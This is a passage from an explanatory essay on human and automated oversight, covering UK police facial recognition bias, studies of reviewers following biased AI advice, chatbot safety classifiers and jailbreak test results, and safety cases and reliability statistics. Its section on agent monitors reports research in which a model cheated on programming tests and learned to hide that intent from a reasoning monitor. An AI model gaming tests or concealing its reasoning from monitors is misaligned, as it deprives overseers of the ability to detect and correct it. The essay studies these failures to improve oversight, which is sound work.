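Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher match threshold. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

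At 25,000 searches a month, this means the number with a potential match fell from 14,000 to 3,500. It's hard to tell how many correct matches the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of them. Either most of the matches that disappeared in police work were false, or the images police use are so poor that correct matches get low scores too. The forces' complaint is much stronger in the second case. The forces could have checked by following up a sample of the lost matches to see how many were correct.

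The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but it may be about 0.8 or lower. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that the software finds over 99% of correct matches at the police setting. In the test, it reached that rate only at thresholds in this range, where the differences between groups were large.

### What the Home Office relied on

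When the results became public in December 2025, the Home Office pointed to its human check. A trained operator must look at every potential match. An investigating officer then reviews any the operator confirms and looks for other evidence. The *Summary* expresses confidence that these practices "protect the public from the identified bias". The police also reissued their training and guidance.

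The summary contains no figure for how many false matches the reviewers reject. The laboratory had left the reviewers' work out of its test, so the government had measured the bias but not the human review it relied on to correct that bias.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned because of a false match. Police and crime commissioners, who are elected to oversee forces, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design", as Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. The data protection regulator learned of the bias only about a week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which it called this "disappointing".

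The government asked the police inspectorate to look into whether the bias had affected anyone. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, summarises the inspectors' findings. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them (roughly 215,600) returned at least one possible match for reviewers to check. In some cases officers relied on a possible match without checking it enough. Forces also failed to record some searches, which makes it harder to find people whom the bias affected or to calculate how often reviewers are right.

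The data protection regulator has since called on police forces that use facial recognition to follow its recommendations and govern their data better (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). In November 2026 the government announced an independent watchdog for police facial recognition (Home Office, 2026, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*).

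Better software would leave the reviewers with less to correct. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were using version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available, and Cognitec says its newer versions are less biased. The laboratory's test led the Home Office to buy a different algorithm, a remedy that reviewers could not have supplied. At some settings, that algorithm showed no significant differences between groups in independent tests.

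### What a reviewer does to a ratio

Suppose reviewers reject 90% of false matches in every group. The rate for Black subjects falls from 5.5% to 0.55%, and the rate for white subjects from 0.04% to 0.004%. Harm falls tenfold, but the rate for Black subjects is still about 138 times the rate for white subjects.

As with the benefits agency's caseworkers, the ratio changes only if reviewers accept a different share of the false matches in each group:

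| False matches rejected, Black subjects | False matches rejected, white subjects | Remaining rate, Black | Remaining rate, white | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 5.5% | 0.04% | 138 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.55% | 0.004% | 138 |
| 80% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.004% | 275 |
| 99.93% | 90% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

Reviewers who are twice as likely to accept a false match for a Black subject as for a white subject double the ratio of false matches between the two groups. To remove the disparity, they would have to catch almost every false match for Black subjects while still missing one in ten for white subjects.

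The evidence on face recognition suggests that any difference is more likely to raise the ratio than lower it. Christian Meissner and John Brigham's *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (2001) combined 39 articles covering nearly 5,000 participants. It found that people were 1.56 times as likely to wrongly "recognise" a new face if it belonged to another race. Most British police officers are white. If they accepted 10% of false matches for white subjects and 15.6% for Black subjects, the ratio would rise to about 215. This is only an illustration, because comparing two photographs is a different task from remembering a face.

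A defender of review can answer that absolute numbers matter more than the ratio. In 100,000 searches for Black subjects who aren't in the database, reviewers who reject 90% of false matches prevent 4,950 false leads, compared with 36 in the same number of searches for white subjects. The check therefore helps most where the software is least accurate, and it shrinks the gap between the groups from about 5.5 percentage points to about 0.55. This is a good reason to keep the check, but it doesn't justify leaving the software as it is, because the 550 remaining false leads still fall on Black subjects, and a higher threshold or a better algorithm could prevent most of them.

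### People who never reach a reviewer

A reviewer can reject a face on the list but can't add one that the software left out. At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false matches in the laboratory's test, but it missed the correct photograph in about 13% of searches for Black subjects, 9% for white subjects and 2% for Asian subjects. Raising the threshold replaced one disparity with another. In police work, the crime victim may suffer most from a missed match, and can't know that the software overlooked the culprit.

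In other uses, the person the tool misses is the one who loses out. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, including 50 strong candidates from each of two groups, and a tool gives the recruiter a shortlist with 40 of the strong candidates from the first group and 20 from the second. Even a perfectly fair recruiter who interviews every strong candidate on the shortlist will see twice as many from the first group. The recruiter can't distinguish the other 40 strong candidates from the hundreds of weak ones left off the shortlist, because nobody sees any of them.

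The only way to find people the tool missed is to look at a sample of those it left out. The Department for Work and Pensions does this by sending employees some benefit requests that its model scored as low-risk.

### How well people compare faces

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on a task much like the police operators' task. Participants saw a passport photograph and a list of similar faces that software had picked from a large database, and had to decide whether the person in the photograph was on the list. Students made mistakes on more than half of the lists of adults, and passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better.

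A group of highly trained facial examiners did better than both by 20 percentage points, so skill matters, but experience alone did not improve the passport officers' results. The Home Office describes its operators as specially trained, but the value of the safeguard depends on whether they perform like the examiners or like the passport officers.

The Home Office could cheaply measure how often operators accept false matches. The laboratory's 3,914 searches without a correct answer produced roughly 100 false matches at a threshold of 0.8, and over 1,000 at 0.7. Police could mix these false matches into operators' ordinary work and count how many they accept, by race and sex. The volunteers gave permission for further tests of police facial recognition, although the forces would need to check that their permission covers this one.

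### Overseers who follow biased advice

Two larger experiments tested whether people correct an AI system that discriminates. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI system or one programmed to be fair.

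Participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so human oversight did not prevent its discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, although participants' own prejudices still affected them. Correcting the system's advice did more to reduce discrimination than having a professional check it. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the system.

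In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations, using CVs matched for quality. Applicants' names and community group memberships indicated whether they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants worked alone, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI system whose racial preferences the researchers controlled.

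People who worked alone, or with an unbiased system, chose applicants of every race at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The bias therefore came from the system, and adding a fair-minded human did not remove it. Some people followed the recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose applicants who defied the stereotypes, so a simple intervention can help a little.

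These were simulations, and participants had less to lose than a manager who hires the wrong person. In the field experiment on college admissions, reviewers' decisions did not depend systematically on which score they saw. Professionals who know their work well and have a full file may be harder to sway. But an organisation can't assume that its reviewers are like this, because 1,400 professionals in another experiment were not.

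### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight. In the 2022 journal version of his article, he argues that reviewers fail and that such policies also make faulty tools look legitimate. A government that wants to use a controversial algorithm can promise that a person will make the final decision. This reassures the public and reduces the pressure to fix the tool or to ask whether the government should use it at all. When something goes wrong, people blame the caseworker or police officer who approved the result, although the agency chose the tool and a company built it.

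The Police National Database fits this description fairly well. The Home Office learned of a serious bias and cited human reviewers as a safeguard, though it had not published their accuracy. If an officer had arrested the wrong person, officials would have said that the officer should have checked more carefully.

Green would replace this with "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision, and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they approved. The burden of proof would lie with the agency, as it does in a safety case. Under this rule, police chiefs who wanted to restore the lower threshold would have had to publish evidence about their operators first.

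The main objection is that public approval takes time, and delay also harms people. Police use these searches to identify violent criminals, and the software was very good at finding the right person in the laboratory's test. The algorithm may also replace human decisions that were even more biased. In Green's first stage, an agency could cite the poor quality of its present decisions as part of its justification. His second stage is harder to defend for minor tools, where a public vote would be a greater burden than any likely mistake.

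Another objection is that some reviewers do catch errors, and a rule based on average performance might discard them.

### When review works

The best evidence that human reviewers can catch a tool's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Child welfare workers there answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate, using a tool that scores the child's risk. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. The workers didn't know about the fault, so they must have noticed that the scores didn't fit the cases.

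Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues then examined four years of decisions in the same office, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9%, but it would have been 20% if workers had always followed the tool. This is evidence from real cases that reviewers can reduce a tool's bias, though a smaller gap doesn't prove that their decisions were more accurate.

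The workers had information that the tool did not use, especially what the caller had just told them. They used it to interpret the score and allow for what it left out. A police operator comparing two photographs has much less to add, because the software has already compared the same faces. The investigating officer can add more, for instance by finding out that a suspect was abroad on the day of the crime. The second stage of the police check is therefore probably more useful than the first, provided that officers look for other evidence. The inspectors found that in some cases officers did not look hard enough.

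The benefits agency's caseworkers can phone a claimant and ask for documents, so they resemble the Pennsylvania workers more than the police operators. This makes it plausible that they clear most wrong flags. But another office's figure of 95% isn't a reliable estimate for this agency, because people's performance in these studies varied widely with the task and the information they had.

### Filters on chatbots

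A company that runs a chatbot can't ask a person to read every reply, but it can use a classifier, a second and usually smaller AI model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. An output classifier reads the chatbot's reply as it appears and stops the reply if it looks dangerous. The two figures that matter are the detection rate, the share of dangerous replies it stops, and the false alarm rate, the share of harmless replies it stops by mistake.

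Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published such figures in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, had a model generate many examples of each, and trained classifiers on the examples. In a test of 10,000 artificial attempts to extract dangerous information, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attempts that would have worked. With them in place, the chatbot refused 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic, which was not a statistically significant difference, and needed 23.7% more computing power.

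Attackers who learn from failed attempts are harder to stop than a fixed set of tests. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system in February 2025, 339 people took part over about a week, and four got past its safeguards on all eight test questions. The artificial test was still useful because it showed that the classifiers greatly reduced the risk, but a company that quoted only the 95% figure from that test would have overstated its protection against determined attackers.

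OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini has a similar figure with a similar weakness. Experts spent about 1,000 hours looking for unsafe conversations about biological threats and flagged 309. In a simulation, OpenAI's monitor caught all but four of them (98.7%). The company acknowledged that the simulation left out people who would change their approach after the monitor blocked them, and said it relied partly on human monitoring to deal with them.

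Anthropic has since reduced false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and testers who attacked it for more than 1,700 hours found one serious weakness. The design has the same limitation as a human check, because the second classifier never checks an exchange that the first one wrongly passes.

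Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in every million exchanges. If ten of those exchanges are dangerous and the system catches them all, the other 490 refusals, or 98%, affect people who did nothing wrong. Most companies would accept this to stop a biological weapon, and a refused user can usually rephrase the question or look elsewhere. That share of mistaken refusals would be much less acceptable if each refusal led to a police report.

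An average also hides who those 490 people are. They may be mostly biology students and nurses asking legitimate questions about dangerous subjects. Who gets flagged can also depend on language. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. A company that relies on a filter therefore needs to audit it for bias, as it would the system behind it.

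### Monitors for AI agents

Some AI systems take actions, such as writing and running code. A monitor for such an agent looks for signs that it is cheating or doing damage. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads this reasoning can catch much more than one that sees only the actions.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of two common forms of cheating, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. But when the researchers trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, it eventually learned to cheat without revealing its intention in its reasoning. A company that trains a model to satisfy a monitor can therefore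 make that monitor less effective.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. A company that measured a 95% detection rate on last year's model would therefore have to measure it again before relying on the same monitor for a new model.

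## Process evidence and product evidence in safety engineering

An AI company can run its monitor on a few thousand known cases of cheating and learn that it misses 5% of them. Engineers who write aircraft software can't measure its failure rate this way, because the software must fail so rarely that any practical test would probably show no failures, whether or not the software was good enough. They came to rely instead on process evidence, which in engineering means evidence about how people built and tested the software. Safety engineers have argued for decades about how much that evidence proves.

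### Why standards prescribe a process

Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail because valves wear out and industries keep records of it. Software fails instead because somebody made a mistake in its design or specification, and a test reveals the mistake only if it recreates the conditions that trigger it. Habli and colleagues report that testing before release can generally demonstrate a failure rate of about one in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, whereas the most critical aircraft software is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, which would take more than 114,000 years to test.

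IEC 61508, a general standard for safety equipment in industry, sets targets anyway. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and engineers choose a level by working out how much risk a safety function has to remove:

| Safety integrity level | Function that acts on demand | Function that runs continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails less than once in 10 demands | Less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours |
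| 2 | Less than once in 100 | Less than one in 1 million hours |
| 3 | Less than once in 1,000 | Less than one in 10 million hours |
| 4 | Less than once in 10,000 | Less than one in 100 million hours |

An emergency shutdown system operates on demand, acting only when a plant becomes unsafe, while a system that steers a vehicle operates continuously.

For software, IEC 61508 lists development techniques and marks which are recommended or highly recommended at each level, so engineers have to do more at level 4 than at level 1. According to the SCSC Newsletter, a periodical for safety engineers, this implies that software developed with the listed techniques should fail no more often than the target allows.

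DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, ranks software by the worst consequence of its failure. Developers must meet 71 objectives if a failure could be catastrophic and 26 if it would be minor. At the higher levels, people other than the developers must also check more of the work. But DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to any level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes its explanation that the available methods of predicting software reliability did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at safety integrity level 4, its highest, although another part of the standard acknowledges that such testing can show little about very reliable software.

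### The inductive gap

A level 3 shutdown function must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Developers who follow the standard can show that they used the level 3 techniques. Habli and colleagues describe a large "inductive gap" between that evidence and the required failure rate. Nearly all safety arguments are inductive, meaning that they make their conclusions probable without guaranteeing them, but here the standard gives no reason to believe that the techniques produce the required rate.

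Researchers at the University of York have made this criticism since about 2000. One of them, John McDermid, concluded in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that more demanding processes produce software that fails less often, though he accepted that his assessment wasn't conclusive. The question is hard to settle because, as Weaver and colleagues point out, investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents and companies treat their failure data as commercially sensitive.

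The computer scientist John Rushby is just as sceptical. His *Scientific Certification* paraphrases the reasoning behind integrity levels as "we'll show how hard we've tried", and describes how engineers can meet a prescribed target and learn almost nothing. Autopilots often work in pairs, with an active one that follows complicated rules about when to start a manoeuvre and a standby that copies it. Suppose engineers use a program to generate a test in which the autopilot enters "roll mode". The program looks for the shortest route, so it puts the autopilot on standby and tells it to enter roll mode. The test meets the target but doesn't exercise the complicated rules, where a mistake would probably be.

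The best defence of process standards is the record of civil aviation. Rushby wrote in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, as opposed to faulty software requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software did what its designers had specified when it repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor. A process that makes code match its specification can't help if the specification is dangerous. The benefits agency has the same problem if its tool correctly carries out an instruction to treat people with two addresses as suspicious.

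It is also hard to credit the record to the standard alone, because airlines have well-trained pilots and regulators investigate accidents thoroughly. Rushby suggests that certification may have depended on a safety culture that current business models are eroding. He thinks prescribed methods work well in fields that change slowly, where a standard can pass on the lessons of past accidents, and less well for new kinds of system. AI is clearly a new kind of system. Even so, an organisation that ignored the standards would lose those lessons, and Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, thinks it sensible to combine compliance with an argument about the particular system.

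### A test result and the work behind it

The York researchers proposed basing the safety case on product evidence instead. But a test result is reliable only if the testing was sound. Two of the researchers, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly, therefore proposed that engineers attach a short process argument to each item of product evidence, explaining why a reader should trust it. The engineers would still describe their tools, staff and record-keeping, but only where a particular result depends on them.

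The benefits agency's small safety case, which promises fewer than 1 wrongly stopped payment per 1,000 honest claimants a year, shows how this works. Suppose the test behind its 1.6% false positive rate covered 5,000 honest claimants, of whom the tool flagged 80. Before relying on that figure, the agency needs to support at least four claims about how its staff produced it:

| Process claim | What may go wrong if it is false | Evidence to attach |
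|---|---|---|
| The testers used the version now in operation | The result describes a different tool | Release record identifying the tested version |
| Investigators decided which claims were honest without seeing the flags | They count some wrong flags as frauds | Written procedure and access logs |
| A competent analyst drew the sample from all claims | The sample leaves out most honest people, whom the tool never flags | Sampling plan and the analyst's qualifications |
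| The software that compiled the results kept every claim | Claims with a missing date of birth, say, disappear | Counts of claims before and after |

Version control can decide whether the safety case holds. Caseworkers confirm 5% of wrong flags, so the agency can keep its promise only if the tool flags fewer than 2% of honest claimants. If the agency tests the tool in January and installs an update in March that flags 2.4%, it will wrongly stop payments to 12 in 10,000 honest claimants, which is over the limit of 10 in 10,000. The January report will still be accurate, but only about the version the agency has replaced.

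The investigators could distort the figure too. If they saw the flags and wrongly judged 30 of the 80 flagged people to be frauds, the test would show 50 wrong flags among 4,970 supposedly honest claimants, or about 1%. Engineers call the means of deciding the right answers in a test the "oracle", and a faulty oracle can make an inaccurate tool look accurate.

Habli and colleagues want the rigour of this checking to depend on how much confidence the safety argument needs in each result. The agency's result of 1.6% is close to its 2% limit, so a modest error could invalidate the safety case. If the test had given 0.2%, the true rate could be nine times higher and still be within the limit. A process standard that prescribes techniques by level can't account for this difference, because its authors don't know which results a particular safety case will depend on.

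Engineers can prove mathematically that a model of some software meets its requirements, but they still need evidence that the model matches the software they install.

### Separating safety from confidence

Safety cases tend to grow as their authors add anything that might reassure a reader. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose splitting each case into two arguments. The safety argument covers only the chain of causes that leads to harm and what interrupts it. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons to believe each step of the safety argument.

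The agency's safety argument is that the tool wrongly flags few honest claimants and that caseworkers confirm few of those flags. The analyst's qualifications belong in the confidence argument rather than the safety argument, because an analyst's lack of training doesn't directly cause any claimant to lose money. They should appear next to the test result they support. The confidence argument also has to defend the safety argument's reasoning, for example by showing that the tool can't stop a payment by another route, such as an automatic suspension after a missed appointment.

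Rushby found both kinds of material in DO-178C's section on reviewing software requirements. Two of the section's seven objectives directly concern whether those requirements match what the wider aircraft system needs, with nothing missing, wrong or superfluous. He interprets some of the other five, such as the objective that requirements be verifiable, as ways to increase confidence that reviewers can check this match properly.

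Hawkins and colleagues call any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence an **assurance deficit**. Suppose the agency's sample happened to include no claimants without a fixed address. The agency doesn't know that the tool treats them badly, but evidence of bad treatment could be sitting in that gap. It has four ways to respond:

- It can change the system, for instance by removing address history from the model.
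- It can change how staff use the system, by processing those claims without the tool.
- It can add an independent line of argument, such as results from another agency with similar claimants.
- It can gather more evidence by testing the tool on claimants without a fixed address.

No organisation can close every gap, so it has to decide which ones to tolerate. Hawkins and colleagues suggest asking how likely it is that contrary evidence exists and how badly it would damage the argument. In their example, the makers of an insulin pump worry that a word processor might have corrupted the design document. Nobody has reported such a fault, and tests of the finished pump would probably expose an error in the document, so the makers can accept the doubt. The agency should be much less willing to accept doubt about how its tool handles claimants without a fixed address, since the tool may already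 flag people who move as suspicious.

The split also makes it easier to see when two pieces of evidence depend on the same doubtful assumption. If the same investigators label the test cases and judge the caseworkers' trial, a single bias could distort both figures.

### Nimrod and paper safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. A year or two earlier, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case that presented the aircraft as safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

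*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) said that the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks open or not properly mitigated, including the fatal one. The aircraft had no fire suppression in the compartment where the fuel and the hot pipe met, and the safety case did not address this. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Military auditors tended to examine how safety cases were produced instead of their substance, so they could confirm that a list of hazards existed without checking whether the aircraft was dangerous.

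Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), questioning whether regulators should rely on safety cases at all. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) draws three criticisms from her work. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest (confirmation bias). They often start writing the safety case after the design is finished, when changes are expensive, and they may treat the document itself as the goal.

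Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, a safety consultant, objected in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she had not substantiated this. A fair comparison would be hard anyway, because offshore drilling is dangerous whether or not the regulator requires a safety case.

Confirmation bias is the most serious of these charges, but it isn't unique to safety cases. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes*, asked why it didn't equally affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf. It may well affect them. Still, a prescribed standard has one advantage, because developers can't leave out a required test whose result they expect to dislike. People writing a safety case choose their own evidence, so they have more room to mislead themselves.

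Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He believed that the Nimrod would not have been lost if the people who wrote its safety case had done the work with proper care. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to discourage people from assuming that the aircraft is safe. He also recommended giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. Caseworkers could similarly help write the benefits agency's case, since they know whether they have time to phone each claimant.

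Supporters concede that there is little proof that safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found almost no rigorous research on whether the money spent on a safety case would do more good elsewhere. They point out that most other safety activities have the same weakness, because serious accidents are rare and no company will build the same system twice to compare methods. The lack of evidence is therefore a reason to be modest about safety cases, but it doesn't favour process standards over them.

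### Looking for reasons to doubt

The main remedy for confirmation bias is to make authors search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt their own argument. Hawkins would have them do this after writing each layer, while they can still change the design. He distinguishes a rebuttal, which is evidence that a claim is false, from an undercutting challenge, which shows that the argument for the claim is weak. If an agency promises that no more than eight honest people will lose payments in a month and an auditor finds 30, that rebuts the agency's claim. The worry that caseworkers knew someone was watching their trial only undercuts the argument, because they may be just as careful on ordinary days.

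In Hawkins's example, the makers of an infusion pump list its hazards as too much insulin, too little insulin and infection. A challenger recalls that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions. The makers add this hazard to the list, but they also have to ask how they missed it and what else they might have missed. Hawkins recommends keeping the resolved challenge in the safety case so that later readers can see what the makers considered.

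Robin Bloomfield and Rushby go further in an approach they call Assurance 2.0. They refuse to sum up confidence in a single number and ask for three separate judgements:

- **Positive:** whether the evidence and reasoning support the conclusion so well that no credible new information would overturn it.
- **Negative:** whether the authors have searched hard for defeaters, and recorded each one with its resolution.
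- **Residual doubts:** which doubts remain, and whether the risk they pose is acceptable.

The agency could resolve the doubt about its trial by hiding flags known to be wrong in the caseworkers' normal work, as the police could do with false matches. If the caseworkers still confirmed only 5% of these flags, the defeater would fail. If they confirmed 15%, the agency would wrongly stop payments to 24 in 10,000 honest claimants instead of 8, and would have to change its claim or its system. Some unusual group of claimants might still fare worse, and managers could accept that residual doubt openly or investigate it further.

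An author who wants a system approved can still list a few weak defeaters and rebut them. The method works much better if the challengers gain nothing from approval and can see the raw evidence. Hawkins includes an independent review for this reason, although he wants the developers to challenge their own work first because they know the system best. The Nimrod safety case was badly wrong even though it had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, so an outsider's involvement isn't enough by itself.

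### Runtime safeguards as safety functions

Runtime safeguards are an established part of safety engineering. According to Weaver and colleagues, a developer can argue that a dangerous software failure cannot happen, that it happens rarely enough, or that the system detects and handles it. Suppose a control program might respond too late. Its developers could analyse the code to show that it always responds in time, or add a watchdog timer, which intervenes when a response is overdue. To rely on the watchdog, they need evidence that it detects late responses and that late responses are rare enough for the system to stay stable.

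This tradition does let a safeguard reduce what developers have to prove about the main system. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a hardware backup when it is impractical to demonstrate that software is safe enough. Rushby similarly advises developers to claim less for a component and deal with the remaining danger elsewhere in the design. If flags stopped payments automatically, the benefits agency would have to show that its tool flagged fewer than 0.1% of honest claimants. If caseworkers review the flags and confirm only 5% of the wrong ones, the agency has to show only that the tool flags fewer than 2%, but it also needs good evidence for the 5%.

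That evidence should come from a trial. Aviation engineers turned to process evidence because the failures they cared about were too rare to measure. The agency can measure the failures it cares about. If its safeguard fails once in 20 demands, which would put it in the lowest band of IEC 61508, a trial with 200 wrong flags would produce about ten failures. A record of the caseworkers' training can help explain a trial result, but it's a poor replacement for one.

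Developers also have to show that the safeguard doesn't fail along with the system. Habli and colleagues give the example of a missile in which two differently built components guard against a premature launch. Having two helps only if they are different enough not to share a fault.

A backup can also fail because nothing triggers it. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost engine power, and its crew found that they were critically low on fuel and landed in Amsterdam. Rushby recounts that the aircraft had two fuel-monitoring computers, and the healthier one was supposed to send the data. Both had faults, and the one the system selected as healthier couldn't send anything. Further backups stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed. Testing each backup on its own might have found nothing wrong.

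Hawkins adds that developers can build an effective monitor only if they know what it must detect. In his infusion pump example, the makers could have fitted excellent alarms for high and low blood sugar and still had no way to detect allergic reactions.

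## The arithmetic of combining tests, safeguards and process evidence

An organisation can argue that a deployment is safe by citing tests the system passed, safeguards that back each other up and a record of careful development. It is hard to work out how much safety these provide together, and the obvious method of multiplying the failure rates is often wrong. Statisticians developed most of the arithmetic for reactors and aircraft, but it applies equally to a chatbot's filters.

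### What a run without failures shows

The usual measure for a safeguard is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on one occasion when somebody needs it. Suppose testers try a safeguard n times and it works every time. If its true probability of failure were p, the chance of such a run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that the probability is no higher than p, the testers need a run so long that a safeguard this bad would manage it at most 1% of the time:

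(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.01) is about −4.6, so the testers need about 4.6/p trials, all of them successful:

| Claimed probability of failure | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
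| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Testing can practically support a claim that a safeguard fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. *Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software* describes a utility company that volunteered to demonstrate this figure statistically for the software protecting a nuclear reactor. The tests have to resemble the demands the safeguard will meet in use, and the testers need a reliable way to tell whether each result is correct.

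Many safeguards fail some of their trials. If the benefits agency's caseworkers wrongly confirm 10 of 200 wrong flags, the best estimate of their failure rate is 5%, but at 95% confidence it could be as high as about 8%. The agency's tool flags 1.6% of honest claimants, so at 8% the agency would wrongly stop payments to 13 in 10,000 of them, above its limit of 10. To show that it stays within the limit, the agency would need a trial with about 1,000 wrong flags, assuming caseworkers again confirmed 5% of them.

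*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that a record without failures proves little about very rare failures. Somebody with no prior opinion who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help much, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

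Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered flight software that is allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. At that failure rate, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. They made an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. Many AI filters are fast enough to test on millions of prompts, so the harder problems are finding realistic prompts and grading the results.

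Littlewood and Strigini found that combining test results with other evidence, such as a developer's good record, raises confidence only modestly. One of their suggestions was to design the surrounding system so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time followed this approach. Under them, no safety-critical software could be assumed to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and a plant that needed greater reliability had to have a second, separate safeguard.

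### Why failure rates do not simply multiply

Suppose a chatbot company has two safeguards, each of which misses 5% of dangerous requests. If they miss requests independently, both miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. But suppose all the misses fall in the hardest 10% of dangerous requests, perhaps those in unusual slang, and each safeguard independently misses half of these. Both then miss a quarter of the hardest 10%, or 2.5% of all dangerous requests, which is ten times as many as in the first case.

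| How the misses fall | Requests that both miss, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Each safeguard always catches what the other misses | 0 |
| Independently | 25 |
| In the same hardest 10%, where each misses half at random | 250 |
| On exactly the same requests | 500 |

Two safeguards that each catch 95% could produce any of the four rows. In the general formula from *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012), the chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the same cases tend to be difficult for both. In the third row, the product is 0.25% and the covariance is 2.25%.

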